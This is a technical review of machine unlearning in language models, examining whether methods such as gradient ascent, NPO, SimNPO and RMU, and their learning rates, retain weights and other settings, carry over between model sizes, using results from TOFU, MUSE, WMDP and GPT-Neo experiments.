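# Transfer of unlearning methods and their settings across language model sizes

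## What unlearning is and what it means to move it to another model size

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on part of its data. Large language models learn from enormous collections of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Demand for unlearning in these models comes mostly from privacy and copyright law. For example, a person may want private details removed from a model, or a publisher may want its books removed. Other work tries to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. In either case, the forget set contains the texts whose knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set contains the texts on which its behaviour must not change.

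Researchers have designed and tuned most unlearning methods on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (written "1B" and "8B"), which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Many models in use are far larger. Tuning again at that size is expensive, so it matters whether a method and settings that work on a small model still work on a large one.

### The retrained model as the ideal

Exact unlearning takes the forget set out of the training data and trains a new model from scratch, which by definition removes the influence of those texts. For a large model, this takes too much computation to be practical. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 family, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and every deletion request would require roughly that many again.

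Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and briefly trains it further. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) both define the goal as a model whose answers are close to those of the retrained model, without the retraining. Most techniques for large models gain their speed by giving up formal guarantees of deletion, according to *SoK* (2026), a systematization of the field. Researchers therefore have to measure what a method achieves, and a measurement on a 7B model is primarily evidence about that model.

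When asked about a person who was not in its training data, a retrained model still produces a fluent sentence, names a plausible profession and gets a few words right. Its score on the forget set is therefore low but not zero, and an unlearned model that scores well below the retrained model has overshot.

### The objective

Most methods minimise a sum of two losses, a loss being a number that training pushes down. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, give the common form:

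$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set or a penalty for diverging from the original model's predictions on that set. Methods differ in their forget loss. Gradient ascent raises the next-token loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but makes smaller updates once the text has become unlikely. Representation misdirection (RMU) disturbs the model's internal states instead of its output.

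The factor λ, which some papers write as α, is the retain weight. Suppose a small change to the model lowers the forget loss by 0.5 and raises the retain loss by 0.2. With λ = 1, the total loss falls by 0.3, so training pushes the model towards the change. With λ = 5, the total loss rises by 0.5, so training pushes the model away from it.

These weights are hard to compare between methods. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) put a separate weight on each term and searched for good values on a 1B model. The search gave 4.10 for the retain loss and 0.12 for the forget loss with NPO, and 0.15 and 3.80 with DPO, a related loss that trains the model towards refusals. The raw losses differ in magnitude between methods, so the same weight has a different effect in each. Papers also differ in where they put the factor. In the method that Di Gennaro and colleagues propose,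 λ multiplies the forget loss, so raising it favours forgetting over retention.

### What grows with size, and what the user must set

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for that token, called the hidden state, and the number of entries in the vector is the model's width. Larger models have more layers and greater width, as in the Llama 3 family, and the parameter count grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers times the square of the width.

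| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 126 |
| Width | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Peak learning rate in original training | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last row gives the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step. It is a setting Meta chose, not a part of the model, and Meta lowered it almost fourfold between the smallest and the largest model rather than using the same rate for every size. These rates were for the original training, so they don't directly show what rate is right for unlearning.

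A setting (or hyperparameter) is any number or choice that the user fixes before training starts. Every method above needs a learning rate and a training length, usually measured in epochs (passes over the forget set), and nearly all need a retain weight. RMU also needs a layer to act on and a steering coefficient c. It pushes forget-set hidden states towards a random target vector, and c is the norm (length) of that vector.

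Some of these settings have no obvious equivalent at another size. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software library and comparison of methods, tried RMU at layers 6, 11 and 16 of a 1B Llama model that has 16 layers. Layer 16 is the top of that model, the middle of the 8B model and a fifth of the way up the 70B model. "The same layer" could therefore mean the same number or the same relative depth (the layer's number divided by the total). Width causes a less obvious problem. RMU's loss adds up squared differences over every entry of the hidden state, so a wider model has more terms in the sum, and a steering coefficient or retain weight that suited 4,096 entries may not suit 8,192.

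Larger models also start with more to unlearn. Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on the same invented facts, then fitted a power law relating model size to how much each model reproduced. The exponent was 0.269 for answers to the original questions and 0.111 for answers to reworded ones. By this fit, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the first score by about 1.9 and the second by about 1.3. The scores cannot exceed 1, and exact reproduction was already close to 1 at 7B, so it cannot rise much further in larger models.

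Tuning on small models saves time and memory. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials, and they report that an experiment on their 1B model takes 15 minutes and 20 GB of graphics memory. An experiment on a 70B model would need much more of both.

### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence on unlearning comes from three tests. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a model on all of it, then try to remove 1, 5 or 10% of the invented authors. Because the facts enter only through this fine-tuning, it is practical to produce the ideal retrained model by fine-tuning a fresh copy without the forget set.

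TOFU has two main scores. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retain set, real authors and world facts, so a single value near zero makes the whole score low. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer. The score is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the retrained one. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), the paper that introduced NPO, treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This threshold is lenient because a high p-value only means that the test found no difference, and the 1% forget set has just 40 questions, which gives the test little data to detect one.

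A model can score above zero on free-form questions without knowing the answers, even though these questions have no guessing rate. Many papers report ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any exposure to the invented authors, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 and the smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.44, presumably because the answers repeat much of the question. This baseline score differs between models, so anyone who moves to a new size has to measure it again.

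*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, with BBC news articles in one version and the Harry Potter books in the other. It scores six things. The first two are verbatim reproduction of the text and answers to questions about it, both measured by ROUGE on a scale of 0 to 100. The third is privacy leakage, or whether an attacker can tell that the forget set was in the training data; random guessing scores 0.5. The other three are utility on the retain set, how well a method performs with larger forget sets, and how well it performs with repeated unlearning requests. On the news version, the retrained model scores 20.8 for verbatim text, 33.1 for knowledge and 55.0 for utility. Those scores are the target, so a forget score of zero overshoots it. Lee and colleagues tested only 7B models.

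WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical security. Each has four options, so random guessing gives 25%. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU alongside it in *The WMDP Benchmark* and measured utility mainly with MMLU, a broad exam in the same four-option format. WMDP is used on ordinary released models. Nobody can filter their original training data and retrain them, so chance level serves as the reference instead of a retrained model. A fixed 25% makes it easy to compare model sizes, but it is probably too strict as an ideal, because a model with sound general knowledge of biology would likely beat chance on some of these questions without having trained on dangerous material. Li and colleagues saw RMU harm general knowledge in this way, as it also sharply lowered scores on the introductory virology and computer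 security parts of MMLU.

### Three senses of transfer

"It transfers to larger models" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Settings transfer means that the same settings work at another model size. In principle, a simple test is to run unlearning on both models with the same learning rate, number of epochs, loss weights and other settings.

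Method transfer is weaker because it requires only that some choice of settings works at the new size, even if the user has to search for it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, with settings chosen for each model, RMU cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B from 63.7% to 31.2% and that of Yi-34B from 75.3% to 30.7%, while MMLU fell by one point on the smaller model and two on the larger. The method therefore transferred to a model five times as large, but these results don't show whether Zephyr's settings would have worked on Yi.

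Showing that a method does not transfer is harder, because a failed run may only mean that nobody found the right settings. Yüce and colleagues ran 50 trials per method on a 1B model, then moved the best settings to 8B and retuned only the learning rate, with five trials each, because a full search at 8B would have taken too much compute. Four of the nine methods they moved kept their 1B learning rate. RMU's increased by a factor of about 4.5, from 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, close to the top of the search range. With only five trials and one setting retuned, a poor result for RMU at 8B would have been weak evidence against the method.

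Robustness transfer concerns what happens after unlearning. Robustness is how far the removed knowledge stays out of reach when someone tries to recover it, for instance by relearning, which is further training of the unlearned model. Two models with identical benchmark scores can differ in robustness. Li and colleagues attacked a fairly large model, the unlearned Yi-34B, with an automated search for prompts that break a model's defences. The search broke the original model's defences in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. But they used only one biology prompt and one cyber prompt, which is weak evidence for any general claim about 34B models.

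As of June 2026, Di Gennaro and colleagues knew of no systematic study of how model size affects unlearning. When they tested the Qwen2.5 family, forgetting was about the same at every size and utility was better in the larger models. This is encouraging for method transfer, at least for the two methods they ran on TOFU.

### Collapse and under-forgetting

When an unlearning recipe fails at a new model size, it usually fails in one of two ways. Collapse is unlearning so strong that the model loses general ability or coherent output. In an invented example, settings from a 7B model lower a 70B model's WMDP score from 78% to 25%, but they also lower its MMLU score from 80% to 26%. Both final scores are close to random guessing, so the WMDP score alone would not show the collapse. Under-forgetting is unlearning so weak that the target knowledge remains. In the same example, WMDP would fall only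 from 78% to 74%, and MMLU would stay at 80%.

Both happen without any change of size. Maini and colleagues show an answer from an unlearned Llama-2-7B that ends by repeating the word "running". On the news version of MUSE, Lee and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent scored 0 for both verbatim text and knowledge, and nearly passed the privacy test. Its utility was also 0, so the method had failed even though its forget scores looked like a success.

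RMU has removed too little in one TOFU study and too much in another. When Di Gennaro and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-7B with previously reported settings, the model still scored about 0.92 in ROUGE on the forget set, against 0.40 for the retrained model, and its utility barely changed. When Dorna and colleagues did their own tuning at 1B, forgetting went beyond the retrained model's level and utility was 0.61, against 0.99 for the retrained model. The two groups used different models and settings, so the difference between their results does not measure the effect of size.

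Either failure also makes a robustness test uninformative. Every attempt to recover the knowledge fails on a collapsed model because it can no longer answer anything, while a model that has forgotten too little still outputs the knowledge without an attack.

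## Gradient ascent: learning rate and training length as models grow

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses the sign of the next-token loss on the forget set. In its plain form, the main settings are the learning rate and the training length, because it has no retain weight, steering coefficient or choice of layer.

### The loss and its missing floor

For a prompt x and an answer y made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the gradient ascent loss is

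$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{forget}}\;\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where N_f is the number of forget-set examples and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Training lowers this sum, which makes the forget-set tokens less likely.

Ordinary training instead lowers −log p, which can't go below 0, its value when p = 1. The reversed loss, log p, has no lower limit. It is −2.3 at a probability of 0.1, and each further tenfold drop in probability lowers it by another 2.3. The loss keeps falling long after the model has, in practice, forgotten the token. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the model can lower this loss either by lowering the target token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) or by raising the logits of other tokens.

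The gradient on the target token's logit also doesn't shrink during gradient ascent. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) notes that the derivative of log p with respect to this logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. In ordinary training, the derivative shrinks towards 0 as the model learns the token, so learning slows down. Gradient ascent lowers p, so the derivative grows from 0.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

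Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, write the same gradient as (1/p)∇p and attribute excessive unlearning to the factor 1/p. The two descriptions agree because the derivative of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), and dividing it by p leaves 1 − p. The gradient with respect to the logit therefore never exceeds 1, but it is largest for tokens that the model has already forgotten.

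Because the loss has no lower bound and its gradient does not fade, training does not stop on its own. According to *Negative Preference Optimization*, each step can move the model's output by a constant amount, so the distance from the original model can grow linearly with the number of steps. That distance is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, so ten steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵ move the model about as far as fifty at 1 × 10⁻⁵. But *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves for simple feedforward networks that weights and gradients can grow without bound under gradient ascent, so late steps may move the model further than early ones.

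Wang and colleagues' results on TOFU show how much the number of steps matters. They trained Llama-2-7B for five epochs at a fixed learning rate, with an added penalty for diverging from the original model on retained data. At their batch size of 16, five epochs come to roughly 13 steps on the 1% forget set, 60 on the 5% set and 125 on the 10% set. Model utility fell from 0.63 to 0.54 with the 1% set and to 0 with the other two. The larger sets also contain more to forget, so the extra steps may not explain all of the difference. Still, a five-epoch setting clearly does not carry over from one forget set to another, even on the same model.

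*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) recommends checking how sensitive a result is to early stopping and step size, because these can make a model appear to have forgotten when it has not.

### Gradient difference

The usual remedy is to add the ordinary loss on the retain set. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) traces this variant, called gradient difference, to work from 2022. Its loss is

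$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{retain}} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where N_r is the number of retain-set examples. In principle this sum has no floor either, since a model could drive the forget-set probabilities to zero while predicting the retain set perfectly. In practice both sets depend on the same parameters. As forgetting damages the retain set, the retain gradient grows, and training can settle where the two gradients cancel. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* describes gradient difference as coming to rest at such a point, close to the edge of collapse. Without the retain term, the loss on retained data exploded within tens of steps and model utility ended at 0.

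Gradient difference is safer to use, but it adds a setting to tune, λ, which affects where training settles. It can still fail badly. On the news version of MUSE, *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a utility of 6.7 for gradient difference, against 55.0 for the retrained model.

### GPT-Neo at three sizes

The claim that larger models unlearn better goes back to Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They ran plain gradient ascent on GPT-Neo, an early family of open models, at 125M, 1.3B and 2.7B parameters, all very small by today's standards.

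The forget set consisted of 32 passages of 200 tokens each, drawn from text in GPT-Neo's training data that is known to be easy to extract. Since the loss has no stopping point, Jang and colleagues supplied one from outside. They used two measures:

- Memorisation accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is the true next token.
- Extraction likelihood comes from giving the model the start of a passage, letting it continue, and counting how many ten-token runs of its continuation occur in the real remainder. The score is an average over starts of every length.

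They computed both on 10,000 passages the model had never seen and called the averages the forgetting threshold. Unlearning stopped once the forget set's averages were at or below this threshold. The table gives averages over five random forget sets.

| | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation accuracy before unlearning | 77.4% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| Threshold for memorisation accuracy | 29.9% | 33.3% | 34.0% |
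| Epochs needed | 17.2 | 13.8 | 10.8 |
| Classification accuracy, before → after | 43.4 → 39.9 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 52.3 → 51.9 |
| Dialogue score (F1), before → after | 9.4 → 2.6 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

Each batch held the whole forget set, so an epoch was a single update, and the procedure took between 10 and 20 updates. The larger models needed fewer updates and kept more ability. Jang and colleagues concluded that larger language models are "strong unlearners".

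The damage depended heavily on the last few updates. Jang and colleagues also tried a looser stopping rule, which only required that text be harder to extract from the model than from OPT, a similar model whose training data contained fewer duplicates. The 125M model met this rule after 11 epochs, with a dialogue score of 8.0. About six more epochs lowered the score to 2.6.

Classification scores also didn't reflect some of the damage. The 1.3B model lost a quarter of its dialogue score with almost no change in classification, which only requires a model to rank given answers, while dialogue requires it to write text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose most in the smallest model, but it rose more in the largest model than in the middle one. On held-out text from GPT-Neo's training collection, it went from 17.8 to 578 at 125M, from 11.5 to 15.8 at 1.3B,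 and from 10.4 to 17.9 at 2.7B.

Jang and colleagues used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for all three models and report varying it only at 1.3B. There, higher rates caused substantial damage, and with lower rates the model did not reach the threshold within ten epochs. A rate that suits the 1.3B model may be wrong for the 125M model, so poor tuning could explain some of the smaller model's collapse.

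The trend is also weaker at other forget-set sizes. Averaging Jang and colleagues' individual runs gives the following:

| | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs needed, 1 passage | 10.0 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Epochs needed, 128 passages | 16.8 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Classification points lost, 128 passages | 7.5 | 5.7 | 7.9 |

The 125M model always needed the most epochs, but the 2.7B model needed more than the 1.3B model in both cases. With 128 passages, the 2.7B model also lost the most accuracy of the three. The evidence that larger models forget faster is therefore fairly good between 125M and 1.3B but poor between 1.3B and 2.7B.

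Splitting the 128 passages into four groups and unlearning one group after another avoided almost all of the damage, and the later groups took only one or two epochs each. The damage also depended on the kind of text. Ten epochs on eight passages lowered the 1.3B model's classification accuracy by 0.4 points when the passages were company emails and by 4.5 points when they were patent texts. A training length tuned on one forget set is therefore a poor guide to another, and it is probably better to carry over a threshold than a number of epochs.

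### The follow-up on the same models

A model can meet a threshold on average memorisation while still having some passages memorised. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) looked for such passages in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*. They ran gradient ascent on the same three GPT-Neo models with passages from the same collection, and kept the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ at every size. In one run on the 1.3B model, the average over 32 passages met the threshold while five passages still had a memorisation accuracy above 60%.

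They then counted outliers, passages that ended above 60% or below 15%. The low ones count as a privacy risk because a model that predicts a passage unusually badly, compared with slightly altered copies of it, reveals that someone removed it. With 32 passages, gradient ascent left on average 9.0 outliers at 125M, 9.4 at 1.3B and 11.6 at 2.7B. The largest model also had the most outliers with 8 and with 16 passages. These counts show that larger models forgot less evenly, but not that they keep more text, because the outliers include both under-forgotten and over-forgotten passages.

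The results for ability partly agree with the earlier study. With 16 passages, the dialogue score fell from 10.3 to 2.3 at 125M, from 12.9 to 11.3 at 1.3B, and from 11.2 to 11.0 at 2.7B. With 32 passages, the score fell by 22% at 2.7B and 19% at 1.3B. Again the smallest model differs clearly from the other two, which are hard to rank.

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou reduced the uneven forgetting fairly simply, by applying gradient ascent only to passages still above a memorisation limit and rechecking the passages after every epoch. On 32 passages, the number of outliers fell to 3.2, 2.2 and 2.0, with the fewest in the largest model. The unevenness therefore seems to come from treating all passages alike, rather than from large models being unable to forget some of them.

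### Forgetting the question but keeping the biography

Both GPT-Neo studies measured forgetting on the same text they used for unlearning. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether the knowledge was also gone in another form. They trained four models from scratch, with 20M, 50M, 124M and 210M parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions and answers about half of the people. The models could also answer questions about the other half with around 80% accuracy, using facts they had seen only in the biographies.

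Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one attribute at a time, such as a person's employer, using only the question-answer pairs. They called the method gradient ascent, but it included a retain loss and so was a form of gradient difference. Afterwards they tested whether the model could still answer the question and complete the biography sentence that stated the same fact.

In the 20M model, question accuracy on the forget set fell below 20%. Biography completion accuracy fell less, especially for people whose biographies had appeared ten times as often in training. It stayed about 20 points higher for them than for the others, even though question accuracy had fallen by a similar amount in both groups.

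The gap between the two tests widened with model size. Larger models lost the answers to the questions while keeping more of the biography text. The same pattern appeared with SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization.

A GPT-Neo model that quickly reaches its forgetting threshold and keeps its other abilities may have removed the knowledge cleanly, or it may have made a narrow change that blocks only one way of getting at it. Jang and colleagues tested only the original wording, so their measurements cannot distinguish the two. If larger models can fit the forget loss with a more specific change, that might explain both the small collateral damage and any shallow forgetting. The evidence supports something closer to the claim that larger models stop reproducing the target text with less damage than the broader claim that they unlearn better.

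Krishnan and colleagues' result has its own confound, because they retuned the settings by size. They used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a retain weight of 20 for the 20M and 50M models, and 8 × 10⁻⁵ and 25 for the 124M and 210M models. All four trained for 20 epochs, so the larger pair was treated more gently, which could itself leave more biography text in place. The fairest comparisons are within each pair, where the settings and the number of layers are the same and only the width differs. The models are also tiny, and the largest is not much bigger than the smallest GPT-Neo.

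Tuning became harder when the same study moved to OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. Krishnan and colleagues used learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for gradient ascent, about thirty times lower than for their 210M model. During the search, they saw collapse more often than effective forgetting. MMLU scores, which were based on answer probabilities, barely moved while the model's free-form answers deteriorated, so they used those answers to choose their settings. Anyone who tunes gradient ascent on a larger model using only multiple-choice tests could easily choose a learning rate that is too high.

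### Possible reasons for faster forgetting

It matters here whether researchers kept the learning rate fixed as models grew.

| Study | Models | Learning rate for gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ throughout, checked at 1.3B |
| Bărbulescu and Triantafillou | GPT-Neo 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ throughout, copied from Jang and colleagues |
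| Krishnan and colleagues | 20M and 50M | 2 × 10⁻⁴, retuned |
| | 124M and 210M | 8 × 10⁻⁵, retuned |
| | OLMo-7B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, retuned |
| Wang and colleagues | Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| | Llama-2-7B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Both studies that used different learning rates used lower rates for the larger models. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) also uses 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Phi-1.5 and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama-2-7B, but only because it reuses the rates from the earlier fine-tuning. These models differ in family and training data as well as size, so the table can't be used to derive a formula relating learning rate to model size.

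Larger models may forget faster because the same learning rate amounts to a bigger step in a bigger model. Adam-type optimisers, which are standard for language models, move each parameter by an amount close to the learning rate, almost regardless of the size of its gradient. A wider layer adds up more of these small changes, so its output moves further per step. Width-aware learning-rate rules correct for this. The explanation fits the lower rates that Krishnan and colleagues settled on, and the GPT-Neo studies can't rule it out because they used a fixed rate. However, it doesn't explain why the larger models suffered less damage, since bigger steps should have done more harm.

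The larger models probably did not have less to forget. The 2.7B GPT-Neo had to lose about 59 points of memorisation accuracy to reach its threshold, compared with about 47 for the 125M model. The larger model also started with higher probabilities (p) on the target tokens, where the gradient's 1 − p factor is smallest.

Another possibility is that a given piece of text changes a larger model less, so that unlearning it disturbs the model less. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) offers some indirect support. It compares Llama models fine-tuned on all of TOFU with models fine-tuned on 99% of it, using a score that rises with the difference in their hidden states. The score was 0.153 at 1B, 0.151 at 3B and 0.101 at 8B. The paper attributes the decline to the greater capacity of larger models but does not test that explanation, and the score barely changes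 between 1B and 3B. The experiment also measures the effect of leaving text out of training, which may differ from the effect of removing it afterwards with gradient ascent.

The narrow change that the biography experiment suggests would explain both the speed and the low damage, because a model needs fewer steps to stop producing one wording than to lose the underlying fact. This explanation fits more of the observations than the others here, but nobody has tested it on the GPT-Neo models by asking for the same content in different words. Krishnan and colleagues tested a second wording and retuned for model size, but they ran every model for 20 epochs instead of stopping each at a common threshold, so their experiment gives no step counts to compare with Jang and colleagues' 17.2, 13.8 and 10.8.

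## Negative preference optimization and its variants across model sizes

Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of text that the model has already forgotten, because its loss has no lower bound. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses a loss whose updates shrink as forgetting proceeds. In principle, this makes the exact learning rate and training length less important, so settings should be easier to transfer to another model size. However, the shrinkage depends on the answer's probability before unlearning, which is usually higher in larger models.

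### How the update shrinks

*Negative Preference Optimization* derives the loss from DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats each forget-set answer as a rejected one and leaves out the preferred one. It compares the current model with the reference model, a frozen copy from before unlearning:

$$r = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

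At the start r is 0, and it becomes negative as the answer y becomes less likely. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{forget}} \log \sigma(-\beta r) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{forget}} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta r}\right)$$

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the sigmoid function and β is a positive setting. As r falls, the loss approaches 0 and can go no lower. Its gradient is

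$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{forget}} 2\,\sigma(\beta r)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2σ(βr), a factor that starts at 1 and falls towards 0.

Suppose unlearning has halved the probability of every token in a 20-token answer. Then r = 20 × log 0.5 = −13.9. With β = 0.1, βr is −1.39 and σ(βr) is 0.2, so the factor is 0.4 and the update is 40% as large as under gradient ascent. The table gives the factor for other answer lengths and values of β, with every token's probability still halved.

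| Answer length | r | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | −3.5 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 20 tokens | −13.9 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 60 tokens | −41.6 | 0.22 | 0.03 | about 0 |

A larger β makes the update fade sooner. As β approaches 0, the factor stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

*Negative Preference Optimization* proves that in logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model, the distance from the original model grows logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO and linearly under gradient ascent. NPO therefore slows down but never quite stops. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with AdamW, which rescales gradients. The paper also notes that multiplying the whole loss by a constant does not change AdamW's effective learning rate. If the factor NPO applies to the gradient shrinks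 equally for every answer, AdamW probably undoes part of the shrinkage. The factor still affects the balance between different answers and between the forget loss and the retain loss.

This may be why NPO can still collapse without a retain term. When Di Gennaro and colleagues ran plain NPO on the news and book versions of MUSE, utility fell to 0 on both. When they added a penalty for diverging from the original model on the retain set, utility was 44.4 on news and 67.7 on books. The retrained models scored 55.3 and 68.7.

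The factor also gives little protection at the start of training. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that it was concentrated around 1 during the first epoch, when NPO behaves much like gradient ascent and utility drops quickly. A learning rate that is too high for the first steps of gradient ascent is therefore probably too high for NPO as well, so it still needs checking on a larger model.

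### Answer length and the reference model

Answer length affects NPO in two opposing ways. The gradient of log p adds up over tokens, so a long answer gets a larger update at first. But r also adds up over tokens, so the factor that scales the gradient shrinks sooner.

Fan and colleagues estimate that the number of steps needed to forget an answer is inversely proportional to its length, a simplification that holds only when β times the length is small. Without this simplification, their equation with β = 0.1 implies that halving the average token probability takes about 2.2 times as many steps for a 5-token answer as for a 20-token answer, and about 2.3 times as many for a 60-token answer as for a 20-token answer. In their experiment on the 5% TOFU forget set, short answers were harder to forget, with a forget quality of 0.58 for the shorter half and 0.81 for the longer half.

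The reference model causes a separate problem. NPO shrinks its updates on an answer as the answer's probability falls relative to the reference model's, regardless of how likely the answer still is. An answer that starts out very likely can therefore still be fairly likely when the updates have nearly stopped.

To test this, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the retain set and half of the forget set, then unlearned both halves of the forget set together. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.47 on the half left out of fine-tuning, but 0.00 on the memorised half. The contrast is extreme because the first half needed no unlearning, but it shows NPO under-forgetting strongly memorised text.

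Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the reference model and divides by the answer's length in tokens, |y|:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{forget}} \log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here γ is an optional margin. Fan and colleagues set it to 0 by default because higher values lowered utility. With γ = 0, the factor on the gradient ascent update becomes

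$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}, \qquad \bar p = p_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where p̄ is the average (geometric mean) probability per token. The factor now depends on how likely the answer is at present, and very likely answers get the strongest push from the first step. In the same experiment with the two halves, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.70 on each.

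β values are not comparable between NPO and SimNPO. On TOFU, Fan and colleagues searched between 0.05 and 0.2 for NPO. For SimNPO, they searched between 1.5 and 3.5 on the 5% forget set, between 2.5 and 5.5 on the 10% set, and between 0.5 and 1.0 on MUSE. The search range for the retain weight also changed, from 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO on TOFU to 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO, presumably because dividing by length makes the forget gradient smaller. All of these models had about 7 billion parameters, so β and the retain weight needed a new search when the method or dataset changed, even at the same model size.

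SimNPO's improvement over NPO varied between benchmarks. On the 10% TOFU forget set, SimNPO kept the original utility of 0.62, while NPO lowered it to 0.55. On MUSE, utility for the books was 48.3 with SimNPO and 23.7 with NPO, but for the news articles it was 39.7 and 37.6. On WMDP, both methods reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions to about chance, but MMLU accuracy fell from 59% to 48% with SimNPO and to 44% with NPO.

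Wang and colleagues instead kept the reference model and computed NPO's factor separately for each token, which also stops the factor from depending on the length of the answer. On the 5% forget set with Llama-2-7B, utility was 0.63 with this token-wise version and 0.53 with ordinary NPO. The best β rose from 0.5 to 4, again because the factor now acts on a single token rather than a whole answer.

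### What changes in a larger model

β acts on log-probabilities, so it has no direct link to a model's width or number of layers. The length of an answer stays the same within a model family that shares a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A family with a different tokenizer may split the same answer into more tokens, which changes r under NPO.

The starting likelihood of an answer changes with model size. In a hypothetical example, a 20-token answer has an average probability per token of 0.60 in a small model and 0.95 in a large one. β is 0.1 for NPO and 2.5 for SimNPO, and the SimNPO factors omit the division by answer length.

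| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability per token | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| NPO factor at the start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NPO factor once the probability is 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| SimNPO factor at the start | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| SimNPO factor once the probability is 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

By the time both models give the answer the same probability, NPO has shrunk the large model's update more than the small model's. With the same β, the large model might therefore need more steps to reach that probability, and stopping early would leave more of the answer in place. SimNPO scales both models' updates by the same factor at the same probability, so in theory its β should carry over to another size better than NPO's. This calculation does not include how quickly each model's probabilities move at a given learning rate, which also changes with size.

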